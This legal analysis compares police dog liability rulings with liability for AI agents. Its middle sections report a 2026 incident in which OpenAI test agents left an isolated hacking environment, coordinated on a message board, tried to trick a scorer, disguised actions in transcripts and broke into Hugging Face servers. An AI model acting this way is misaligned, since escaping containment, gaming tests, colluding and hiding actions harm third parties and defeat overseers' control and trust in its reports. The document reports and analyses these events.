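# What police dog law suggests about liability for AI agents

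## The legal rules on harm by dogs and the AI question

Liability law determines who pays when someone suffers harm. Most of its rules fit cases in which the person who did the harm also chose to do it. Dog bites fit these rules poorly. An owner or a police officer sends the dog out, the dog bites someone of its own accord, and a court has to decide whether the person who sent it must pay. Companies now sell software that raises the same question, because it takes a goal from a person, works out its own way of reaching it, and sometimes harms a stranger in the process. Courts have a long record of rulings on dogs but have decided very few cases about such software.

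The answer depends heavily on which rule a court applies. In an invented example, a florist sends her trained dog across the road with an order in its pouch, and the dog bites a pedestrian on the way. The same afternoon, she asks an AI agent to find her a slot in a full cold-storage warehouse. The agent gets into the warehouse's booking system, cancels a fishmonger's reservation and takes the slot for her, and the fish spoils. The florist ordered neither the bite nor the cancellation and would have forbidden both.

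### AI agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little human direction. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) contrasts agents with AI systems that only produce text or images. Kolt calls those systems tools because a person picks one, gives it a narrow task and stays in control. Engineers build an agent by giving a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) a way to split large tasks into small ones, a memory, and access to outside software such as search engines or payment systems. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user sets the goal but doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, when it must ask for consent, or whether it can hand part of the work to other agents.

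The legal difficulty starts with how developers make AI systems. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares a traditional program to a vending machine because the programmer fixes its response to every input in advance. A spam filter that learns from examples, by contrast, forms rules for sorting mail without a programmer having to write them. The people who build or use such a system therefore cannot fully anticipate what it will do.

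Those people have different roles. The developer is the company that trains an AI model and can change it. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an AI agent to work, and is sometimes also the developer. When a business offers an agent to its customers, the customer who types in the errand is a user. The florist runs the agent for her own shop, so she is both operator and user.

### Two ways of training a police dog

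Police patrol dogs search for people and help arrest them under the direction of an officer called the handler. Many of the dogs bite on command. *The Racialized Violence of Police Canine Force* (Wasilczuk, 2023) cites a count of 32,951 police dog bites in US emergency-room records from 2005 to 2013. In one Maryland county, only about a third of the people bitten went to an emergency room. If that share held nationally, the total would be above 93,000.

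Trainers use two main methods. A bite-and-hold dog seizes a person and does not let go until the handler calls it off or pulls it away, according to the National Police Accountability Project (2024), an advocacy group that wants police to stop using dogs this way. A bark-and-hold dog barks at a person who keeps still. It will usually bite if the person runs or tries to hit it, according to a text from the Office of Justice Programs, a branch of the US Justice Department. In that text, the method is called circle-and-bark.

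Some police forces consider bark-and-hold gentler than bite-and-hold. The Detroit Police Department's *Canine (K-9) Operations* (2022) commits the force to a "find and indicate" method and describes bite-and-hold as "more aggressive". But the Police Executive Research Forum, a US association for police leaders, objects in its *Guidance on Policies and Practices for Patrol Canines* (2020) that with bark-and-hold, the dog decides whether a person is trying to flee, and therefore whether to use force, which makes the handler less accountable. This objection matters a good deal for AI. The guidance also cites a 2006 study by the criminologist Charlie Mesloh, who found that bark-and-hold dogs bit in a larger share of apprehensions than bite-and-hold dogs. Mesloh guessed that handlers sent bark-and-hold dogs out more freely because they trusted the dogs to judge.

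One study whose result has only a conjectured cause is weak evidence, and the Forum asks for more research. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because when a bite-and-hold dog searches a dark building off the leash, the dog still chooses whom to bite, even though the handler decided to send it. According to the Office of Justice Programs, this is why handlers who use the method accept that they should not send a dog out of their sight.

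Stanford Law School's model policy *Canines* (2025) separates finding a person from biting them. The dog finds the person, alerts the handler and waits. It may bite only on a separate command, after the officer has tried every safe alternative, and only if the handler can see the person, who must be a suspect in a listed offence and pose an imminent threat. An AI operator can similarly either let an agent judge for itself when a drastic step is justified or make it stop and ask. If Mesloh's guess is right, operators who trust an agent's judgement will also give it riskier tasks.

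Under either method, the handler remains responsible. The Police Executive Research Forum wants handlers to be held accountable for any force that results from the use of their dogs, even off the leash. A dog's unpredictability does not excuse the handler either. The Ohio Attorney General's bulletin for police, *Can a canine officer's handler be civilly liable*, acknowledges that nobody can predict with full certainty what a police dog will do, and treats this as a reason to keep up its training.

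### The constitutional claim against police

People bitten by police dogs in the United States often sue under section 1983 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a federal statute that dates from 1871, when Congress was trying to suppress Ku Klux Klan violence in the South. It imposes liability on "every person" who deprives someone of a constitutional right "under color of" state law, which roughly means while using power that a state has conferred. Section 1983 does not create the right itself, so people bitten during an arrest rely on the Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable seizures. A seizure is a government restraint of a person by means intentionally applied. Force used in a seizure is excessive if it is unreasonable in the circumstances.

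The test of reasonableness comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a Supreme Court case that did not involve dogs. In November 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt the start of an insulin reaction and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue and hurried out again. Connor, a police officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, found this suspicious and stopped the car. Backup officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's pleas for sugar and threw him headfirst into a police car. He suffered a broken foot and an injured shoulder, and he had done nothing wrong at the shop. The lower courts rejected his claim under a test whose factors included whether the officers had acted "maliciously and sadistically".

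The Supreme Court, in the opinion that FindLaw reproduces, threw that test out and sent the case back. Motive is irrelevant. A court has to ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. Judge King (2026), in *Harrold v. Hagen*, a recent police dog ruling, lists the three factors that courts take from *Graham*:

- how severe the crime was;
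- whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to the officers or others;
- whether the suspect was actively resisting arrest or trying to flee.

According to FLETC's *Part II*, a lesson from the federal government's police training centres, police may generally use more intrusive force when the crime is more serious. Much depends on the facts of the case. In *Miller v. Clark County* (2003), Judge Gould found no violation when a deputy ordered a dog to bite and hold a suspect until other officers arrived, less than a minute later.

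A claimant who proves excessive force may still get no damages from the officer. As King sets out, qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. The doctrine is meant to protect police from liability for "bad guesses in gray areas", but judges disagree sharply about how closely an earlier case must match the current one before a right counts as clearly established.

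Cities have a different protection, which goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monell v. Department of Social Services of the City of New York* (1978). Female employees had sued over an official policy that forced pregnant workers to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it. The Court held that a city counts as a "person" under section 1983 and is liable when its own policy or custom causes the violation, but not merely because it employs the wrongdoer. Someone seeking damages from a city for a dog bite must therefore show more than a handler's mistake. Poor training is enough only if it amounts to deliberate indifference, which means ignoring a known or obvious risk.

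These rules bind only the government. Section 1983 covers only people who act under color of state law, and only government actors can carry out a Fourth Amendment seizure. The pedestrian and the fishmonger therefore have no constitutional claim against the florist. Like the florist, a private company that operates AI agents does not have to pass the *Graham* test and gets no qualified immunity. A police department that ran an AI agent would be in a different position, and a contractor who worked jointly with officials might be too. Even then, the excessive force test would fit few of the harms that software causes, because an act such as canceling a reservation does not restrain anyone.

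A court could not simply apply the police dog rulings to a private AI operator, but it could borrow their reasoning. Judges in these cases have had to work out how much control a handler kept after releasing the dog, and whether the people in its path had a warning and time to act on it. They have also had to decide where the human fault lay, which could be in the order to bite, in a failure to call the dog off, or much earlier in its training. The same questions arise for an AI operator. The *Graham* factors are less useful, since a fishmonger who loses his reservation is not suspected of any crime and has not resisted anyone.

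### Ordinary tort law

Private people and companies are liable under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, which in the United States is mostly state law. Police officers can face tort claims too. In *Harrold*, the plaintiff brought five claims under Virginia law as well as a constitutional claim.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the damage. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. For the dog, the precaution is a leash and someone to hold it, which takes the florist a few minutes. For the agent, it might be a setting that requires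 her approval before the agent changes anything outside her own accounts. If she switched that setting off to save time, the fishmonger has a decent case. If nobody in her position would have expected a booking assistant to break into a warehouse's system, P looks tiny and he may well lose.

Many scholars conclude from cases of this kind that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing tort law. Herbosch disagrees. He compares proving causation in AI cases to proving it in medical malpractice cases, which courts decide even though it is often uncertain what difference the treatment made. He wants targeted changes to the law rather than a new regime. Dog law gives his view some support, because owners can rarely foresee a particular bite and courts have long decided such cases.

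Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Many US states impose it on dog owners by statute, so in those states the pedestrian will usually win however careful the florist was. Elsewhere, judge-made common law applies the scienter rule, under which the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the particular animal had a dangerous tendency to do that kind of harm. Lawyers call this tendency a propensity. If the florist knew her dog had bitten customers before, she is strictly liable. The fishmonger has no equivalent rule to rely on because the scienter rule covers only animals, though some scholars propose that the law treat AI agents as dogs.

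Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If the florist's assistant had carelessly let the dog loose on the delivery, the florist would have to pay for the harm even if she was not at fault. *Monell* rules out this kind of liability for cities under section 1983. A private company whose engineer carelessly gives an AI agent too much access is therefore more exposed to liability, in this respect, than a city whose officer mishandles a dog.

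It is unclear whether the law could treat the AI agent itself as the employee. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, in which computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The drafters added the words "at present", and scholars have argued about the point since. Matthew Scherer thinks agency law could accommodate AI, because it already deals with human agents who use discretion and depart from their instructions. Simon Chesterman replies that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority, so the doctrine would fail in exactly the cases where the AI departed from its instructions, such as the florist's. But his objection is stronger against agency in general than against vicarious liability, since employers are often liable for acts they had forbidden if the employee was doing the job at the time.

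Under product liability, a victim can sue whoever made or sold a defective product. US courts have divided over whether a live animal is a product, so the pedestrian is unlikely to succeed against the dog's breeder. The fishmonger can try suing the agent's developer. Herbosch argues that AI largely resembles traditional products, and that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, meaning that the product departs from its maker's own design. This classification matters because liability for manufacturing defects is strict, whereas a claim that the design itself was bad often depends on whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to negligence. Unlike a dog breeder, a developer can also change the model after release. If the developer knew of earlier break-ins and did not change the model, the fishmonger could add a claim in negligence.

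## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, a real company found itself in much the same position as the invented fishmonger. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could hack. Hundreds of the AI agents in the test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. OpenAI had not told them to. It was both developer and operator, because it had trained the models and set the agents to work, and it had no customer to share the blame with.

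### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was testing its GPT-5.6 Sol model and "an even more capable" unreleased model, the Pennsylvania news outlet City & State PA (2026) reported. The test environment was meant to be isolated. The agents worked on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent received a piece of software and had to exploit a specified weakness in it to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI therefore did order the agents to attack something, but according to the public broadcaster KQED, it did not tell them to leave the test environment.

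The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them study its records on site.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some had an impossible task because ExploitGym included, by mistake, certain weaknesses that could not be exploited. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so they found traces of one another on an internal service they all used. On the evening of 8 July one agent set up a message board there. By the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files.

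Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They did not submit them, because they assumed the automated scorer would check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. They spent days looking for ways around the check they assumed was there. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing, choosing agents that were running out of budget.

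The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might have shown how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found valid Hugging Face credentials that anyone could see online, and shared them with the others. By the afternoon of 11 July agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and moving further into its systems. About 700 agents took part. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the runs ended for reasons the investigators do not know.

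In its August report, OpenAI gave a slightly different motive, saying that the agents were seeking answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think that tricking the scorer mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no answer. The difference would probably matter little in court, because on either account the agents attacked a third party to score well on a test that OpenAI had set them. That is closer to a police dog biting the wrong person during a search than to one running off after a rabbit.

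The comparison with dogs is weaker here because a dog that bites a bystander does not understand the limits of its orders, while agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They noted this in the reasoning that these models write out before acting, which the investigators could read. They joined anyway, arguing that the cheating research would be widely useful, and showed a general inclination to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

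Hugging Face was the main victim. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 attacker actions in its logs from 9 to 13 July and estimated that the intruders were inside its infrastructure for about two and a half days. They reached the production database that runs its live service. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

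### Safeguards and warning signs

The models that OpenAI sells run alongside classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests, but OpenAI left these out of the test. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states quoted the company's statement that the agent ran "without production classifiers used to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity". OpenAI had a sensible reason to leave them out, since nobody can measure how well a model hacks while a filter stops it from hacking. But this made the isolation of the test environment the main safeguard. A trainer may reasonably take the muzzle off a dog for a biting exercise if he has checked the gate, but the attorneys general allege that OpenAI failed to check that the test environment was isolated.

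It is less clear what OpenAI knew. The company says it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If that is right, nobody at OpenAI could have called the agents off, because nobody knew what they were doing. But California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" evidence that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. EconoTimes gives two of the state's examples, both from May and June. Agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language, and made roughly 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki.

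The words "ignored or missed" cover two different kinds of fault. A company that missed the signs may have been careless, but one that saw them and carried on took a known risk. The law treats that as much more serious, and it can expose a defendant to punitive damages.

Wijk and colleagues cannot settle this point. Their main task was to explain how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. Their scope did not include incidents from earlier training, OpenAI's own investigation, or a later episode in which agents compromised the company's internal systems. A court would need emails, alerts and testimony to establish what the staff knew.

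Even when studying the agents' behaviour, Wijk and colleagues worked under constraints. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what an agent did and reasoned in a single run. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators write that they noted any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

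Some of the records were also false. Agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, always on a small scale. At least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader, but a falsified transcript would also mislead a judge.

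None of this casts much doubt on the main account. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs, and OpenAI accepts that its agents carried it out. The exact figures and the agents' motives are less certain. The account of motive assumes that the models' written reasoning is a fair guide to why they acted.

### California's claims

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in August. His office announced a subpoena for information at the end of September in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

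One of the state's two claims is public nuisance. In California this means, roughly, a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Blocked roads and polluted rivers are traditional examples, but California courts have also applied the claim to lead paint. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The claim is therefore mostly about a continuing danger, and Hugging Face's losses are evidence of it.

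The other claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its containment was too weak. Dog law offers little guidance on this claim because it concerns what the company told people.

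Bonta rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew that its models could break into computer networks and that they sometimes took destructive or deceptive steps to complete a task. He also says it removed their safeguards, put them in a flawed environment and did not watch them properly. On this account, the human fault was the decision to run the test under those conditions, which came before the attack began. It would not matter that nobody could have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim.

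Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The value of this number as evidence depends on when the incidents happened and what "lost control" means, which the early news coverage did not report. Only incidents before the attack in July would help to show that OpenAI could have foreseen it. "Lost control" could mean that an agent broke into another company or only that it ignored an instruction.

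California makes these allegations "on information and belief", which means that it believes them but lacks first-hand knowledge. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents reached the internet despite controls meant to isolate them, and that they broke into Hugging Face. The open issues are whether OpenAI should have foreseen this, whether it misled the public, and whether its testing is a nuisance.

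The state wants a court to end the alleged nuisance and make OpenAI change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Eighty losses of control would come to $200,000, and 17,600 hostile actions to $44 million. If the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would come to $2.5 billion.

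### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that the company takes misalignment (AI behaviour that its makers did not intend) seriously. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. Bonta disputes that the company has been open, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

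OpenAI may argue something quite different in court from what it told the press, but the point about other labs could help either side in a dispute over liability. If every lab struggles to contain its agents, OpenAI's precautions may have been as good as anyone's, and courts do consider common practice when they decide what reasonable care requires. But a problem that every lab has identified is also one that OpenAI could foresee. Common practice doesn't settle the matter either. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge behind the B < P × L formula, held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs had them at the time. Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting available precautions.

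OpenAI's improvements since July would probably not count against it. California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later precautions to prove earlier carelessness, so that defendants are not discouraged from fixing problems.

### What Hugging Face would have to prove

A victory for California would not compensate Hugging Face. The attorney general brings a case like this on behalf of the people of the state. The Unfair Competition Law allows him to seek an injunction and civil penalties, as the California Attorney General set out in an unrelated complaint against the carmaker Hyundai. The penalties go to public bodies. Private plaintiffs can also sue under this law, but they cannot recover damages under it. Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover what it spent investigating the break-in and repairing the damage.

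On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit did not own the servers, but the company that did could also sue under this law, which lets the owner of a computer system recover its losses, including the reasonable cost of checking for damage.

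Hugging Face could easily show that it had given no permission, but proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" would be harder. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But knowing that agents are misbehaving somewhere is different from knowing that they are inside a particular company's servers. The agents' written reasoning does show that they were aware the attack was out of bounds. To use it, a court would have to treat a model's output as the knowledge of the company that runs it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that computer programs are only instruments. California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but the claimant must still prove knowledge.

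Negligence does not require knowledge, and carelessness looks provable. Checking that the environment was isolated and assigning people to monitor its outgoing traffic would have cost little compared with the likely loss from hundreds of hacking agents on the open internet. Causation should not be difficult to prove either, since the logs and transcripts record much of what the agents did.

Hugging Face's claim could fail because of the kind of damage it suffered. California courts generally do not let a business recover in negligence for purely financial loss. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to local businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak. The rule does not block claims by the pedestrian, whose dog bite is a physical injury, or the fishmonger, whose fish spoiled. Hugging Face probably lost mostly staff time, money spent on security and some of its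 customers' trust. It would have to persuade a court that tampering with its servers or data counts as property damage, or that it deserves an exception.

OpenAI might also blame whoever left the credentials exposed. If Hugging Face did, a California court could reduce its damages in proportion to its fault. Bonta argues that outsiders should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments.

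### Where the dog cases could help

The rulings on dogs do not deal with server logs or financial loss. They do deal with the conduct of the person who set the animal to work, and five questions about OpenAI's conduct have close counterparts in them:

- **The decision to deploy.** OpenAI ordered its agents to hack, but only inside a test. Is it responsible for everything that followed from starting the test, or only for the attacks that it ordered?
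- **The unintended victim.** No one at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. Does a person whom the handler never meant the dog to bite have a weaker claim than the suspect?
- **Supervision.** The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before the victim stopped them. How closely must an operator watch, and does failing to notice count as an excuse or as a fault?
- **Test records.** OpenAI had transcripts and scores from its agents' runs, some of them falsified by the agents. How much can such records prove about an agent's reliability, and what happens to a supervisor who does not read them?
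- **Prior knowledge.** If OpenAI knew in June that agents were flooding a code library with packages, did it know that they had a propensity to break into companies, or only that they were a nuisance?

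## Harrold v. Hagen and the duty to warn and call off

On the night of 26 December 2021, Richard Harrold broke the glass door of a used car dealership in Chesterfield County, Virginia, and set off the alarm. When the police arrived, he went upstairs and hid in a storage room. Officers shouted at least six warnings that they had a dog. Officer Lewis Hagen then found Harrold, and Hagen's dog, Kona, mauled him. Harrold sued for excessive force, and a trial judge dismissed the claim. On 28 April 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, revived it by two votes to one.

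Together with three other recent appeals, the ruling suggests that a handler has three separate duties. He must have a good reason to release the dog, normally warn first, and stop the bite once the reason for it has gone. A handler who fulfils one duty can still be liable for breaching another.

### What Harrold alleges

Hagen asked the trial judge to dismiss the suit before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, judges must assume that the plaintiff's account is true unless a video blatantly contradicts it. The facts in this section are therefore Harrold's version, and Hagen has not yet given sworn testimony.

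Harrold was 44, weighed 145 pounds and had lost his left leg below the knee. As King recounts the allegations, he has a medical condition that can make him do things he later does not remember. He planned to wait in the storage room until someone arrested him, and he called out that he was not a threat. Hagen found him curled up on the floor with his head down, gave him no order, and silently signalled to Kona to bite. Kona bit his buttocks, genitals, legs and stump and destroyed his prosthetic leg. Harrold needed a tourniquet at the scene to stop him bleeding to death. He had never reached for the small utility knife that officers later found in his pocket. He pleaded guilty to trespassing and vandalism, both misdemeanours.

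### A good reason to release the dog

The first *Graham* factor is the severity of the suspected crime. Hagen describes the break-in as a felony burglary. Harrold eventually pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, but that doesn't matter much, because the test depends on what an officer could reasonably believe at the time. But a serious crime is not enough to justify a bite.

The Tenth Circuit's *Luethje v. Kyle* (2025) is a good example. In February 2022 a neighbour in Douglas County, Colorado, reported that a man had broken the front window of a house and run off. According to Tyler Luethje, who lived there, sheriff's deputies knocked out the rest of the glass and put a dog called Sig through the window with orders to bite anyone inside. About thirty seconds later Sig found Luethje asleep in bed. Luethje had broken the window himself to get in, and prosecutors never charged him. His account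 is also untested, and the sheriff's office told DC Journal that the full facts would show the deputies had acted "legally and properly". The judges assumed the deputies reasonably suspected a burglary and counted this factor in their favour. They still held that the force Luethje described was excessive, because the other two factors weighed strongly against it.

The Tenth Circuit considers the second factor, whether the person posed an immediate threat, the most important. Luethje was asleep. The deputies' lawyer conceded that they were in no immediate danger outside the house, but argued that someone inside might have been. The judges replied that the house was quiet, and that a dog with orders to bite anyone could just as easily have bitten a burglar's victim. In Harrold's case, the majority saw no immediate threat from a man who lay motionless and cornered in a building full of police.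 Judge Richardson, who dissented, argued that Hagen could not have known this, because Harrold's hands were out of sight and a man who has just smashed a glass door may well have a tool or a weapon. Richardson describes the body camera footage as showing Harrold kneeling behind a box, from where he could have sprung up with his knife.

The third factor is whether the person was resisting or trying to flee. Luethje did not know he was being arrested until Sig bit him. Harrold had gone upstairs and ignored the officers' shouts, but the majority held that by the time Hagen found him, he was at most resisting passively. Richardson objected that the majority's reasoning isolates the bite from everything that led up to it. He relied on *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must consider earlier events too.

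A handler cannot see through a box, as Richardson says, but Kona was on a leash, and on Harrold's account Hagen could have taken a few seconds to order Harrold to show his hands. Officers did something similar in *Putman v. Harris*, an earlier case that Richardson cites. They found Putman, who was reportedly suicidal and possibly armed, in a ditch, pointed a gun at him and told him that the dog would bite if he did not comply. He refused, and the court accepted the bite as reasonable. Richardson asks why a thirty-second bite was lawful in *Putman* but not in *Harrold*. A plausible answer is that Putman refused an order given to his face, though Richardson notes that Hagen shouted two of his warnings in the room where Harrold was hiding.

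### The value of a warning

The trial judge agreed that, on the facts alleged, Hagen had used excessive force. But she granted him qualified immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that a handler who has already shouted warnings must give another just before the bite.

Judge King, writing for the majority, replied that she had asked the wrong question, because Harrold was complaining about the attack itself. He defined the relevant right as an unarmed, unthreatening and passively resisting suspect's right to be free from gratuitous force by a police dog. He found that right in *Meyers v. Baltimore County* (2013), a case about a taser. Police had lawfully shocked a man three times while he held a baseball bat, then unlawfully shocked him seven more times after he had dropped it and several officers were sitting on him. King held that it makes no difference whether the excessive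 force comes from a taser or a dog. He left open whether the handler of a leashed dog must give a final warning.

This reasoning fits the purpose of a warning, which is to give people a chance to surrender before they get hurt. If Harrold was already lying still and waiting for arrest, he could do little more to comply, and the earlier shouts did not create a need for force. Lexipol's *A K-9 Warning Matters — But It’s Not Everything*, a commentary for police officers, draws the same lesson from the case.

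Richardson mainly objected that King defined the right too vaguely for an officer to know what he may do. Weeks earlier, in *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), the Supreme Court had granted immunity to an officer who warned a protester at a sit-in and then used a painful wristlock to move her. It held that a rule against "gratuitous" force is too general unless it specifies which circumstances make the force gratuitous. Richardson also argued that *Meyers* concerned a man whom the police had already secured, whereas Hagen used Kona to secure Harrold. King answered that *Zorn* and the other rulings Richardson cited came at a later stage of litigation, after the parties had gathered evidence.

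Richardson has a strong argument on immunity, but it concerns whether Hagen must personally pay damages, and a private AI operator has no such immunity. The disagreement about whether the bite was lawful is still relevant to AI operators. On that question, both judges thought that warnings mattered but were not sufficient. Richardson wrote that warnings do not automatically justify force. He also wrote that he would not have dissented without the footage of Hagen's warnings, because the Fourth Circuit treats releasing a dog without warning as unreasonable in itself.

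The Eighth Circuit's *Cameron v. City of Des Moines* (2026) deals with a handler who gave no warning. In April 2022 police in Des Moines, Iowa, surrounded a house to arrest Tyrone Cameron for a murder committed five days earlier. He jumped off the roof and tried to run. Officer Daobandon Meunsaveng, who had shouted "Hey, Tyrone!" when he saw him on the roof, released his dog, Bero, without a warning. Cameron was a violent offender whom the police believed to be armed, so this was a much better reason to release a dog than Hagen or the Colorado deputies had. (A jury later acquitted him of the murder.)

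The judges nevertheless held that a jury could find the release excessive. They accepted that Cameron was dangerous, but the city had not explained why a warning would have made him more dangerous. A warning usually lowers the risk of a fight, because it makes surrender more likely. Another officer had told a resident of the house that somebody would get bitten if she was not honest with him, but the judges did not count this as a warning to Cameron because nothing established that he could hear it. They also did not accept Cameron's argument that one of Meunsaveng's colleagues should have called out during the roughly five seconds that Bero was running. By then, Meunsaveng had already released the dog without giving Cameron a chance to surrender.

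In the commentary *No Warning = No Sure Path to Qualified Immunity*, Wallentine, a retired police chief, tells handlers that what happens before they release the dog can matter as much as how long the bite lasts.

### Stopping the bite

Cameron lost his claim that the bite lasted too long. Bero held him for about fifteen seconds while officers handcuffed him, and the judges found this reasonable even though he had stopped resisting. He had jumped off a roof moments before, and an officer could fear that his surrender was a ploy. Once Cameron was in handcuffs, Meunsaveng took about two seconds to pull Bero off by the collar and pry the dog's jaws open with a break stick. Cameron argued that Meunsaveng should have used a verbal command instead. The judges did not decide whether Meunsaveng's method was unreasonable, because Cameron could not point to any earlier case on how to remove a dog.

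The Ninth Circuit's *Rosenbaum v. City of San Jose* (2024) is almost the reverse. In September 2019 police in San Jose, California, answered a report of domestic violence and found Zachary Rosenbaum at the top of a staircase. For six minutes they told him to come down, and they warned him that a dog would bite him if he refused. He kept asking why he was under arrest. Officer Hymel Dunn then sent up his dog, Kurt. Rosenbaum complained that Kurt kept biting him for more than twenty seconds after he was lying on his stomach with his arms stretched out. Whether Dunn was entitled to send the dog was not an issue in the appeal. Body camera video generally supports Rosenbaum's account. It shows one officer standing on his legs, another with a foot on his shoulder, and Dunn saying "good boy" to the dog. Rosenbaum needed several operations.

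The judges denied the officers immunity. Since at least a 1998 case about a man hiding under a car, the law in their circuit had clearly barred handlers from letting a dog keep biting someone who had fully surrendered and was under police control. Dunn's warning did not change this.

Cameron's and Rosenbaum's cases came out differently because of how much control the officers had over each man, not because one bite lasted about fifteen seconds and the other about twenty. The Iowa officers were still handcuffing a murder suspect who had just tried to escape, while on Rosenbaum's account the San Jose officers already had him pinned down at gunpoint. A longer bite can also be lawful if the handler could not have ended it sooner. In *Miller v. Clark County*, the dog was out of sight in dark woodland when the deputy heard a scream. The deputy took 45 to 60 seconds to get there and called the dog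 off as soon as he saw that the man was unarmed. The Ninth Circuit treated his promptness as central to why the bite was lawful. In Luethje's case, by contrast, the deputies allegedly stood beside the bed and questioned him for about a minute while Sig was still biting his arm.

A handler may have to stop a bite that he never ordered. KTVU's *Siccing K-9 for long duration constitutes excessive force, judge rules* describes a case from Brentwood, California, in which a police dog bit a woman hiding in bushes before its handler officially gave any command. The judge held that, whether or not the first bite was justified, a jury could find a violation because the bite continued for 40 seconds after she indicated her surrender.

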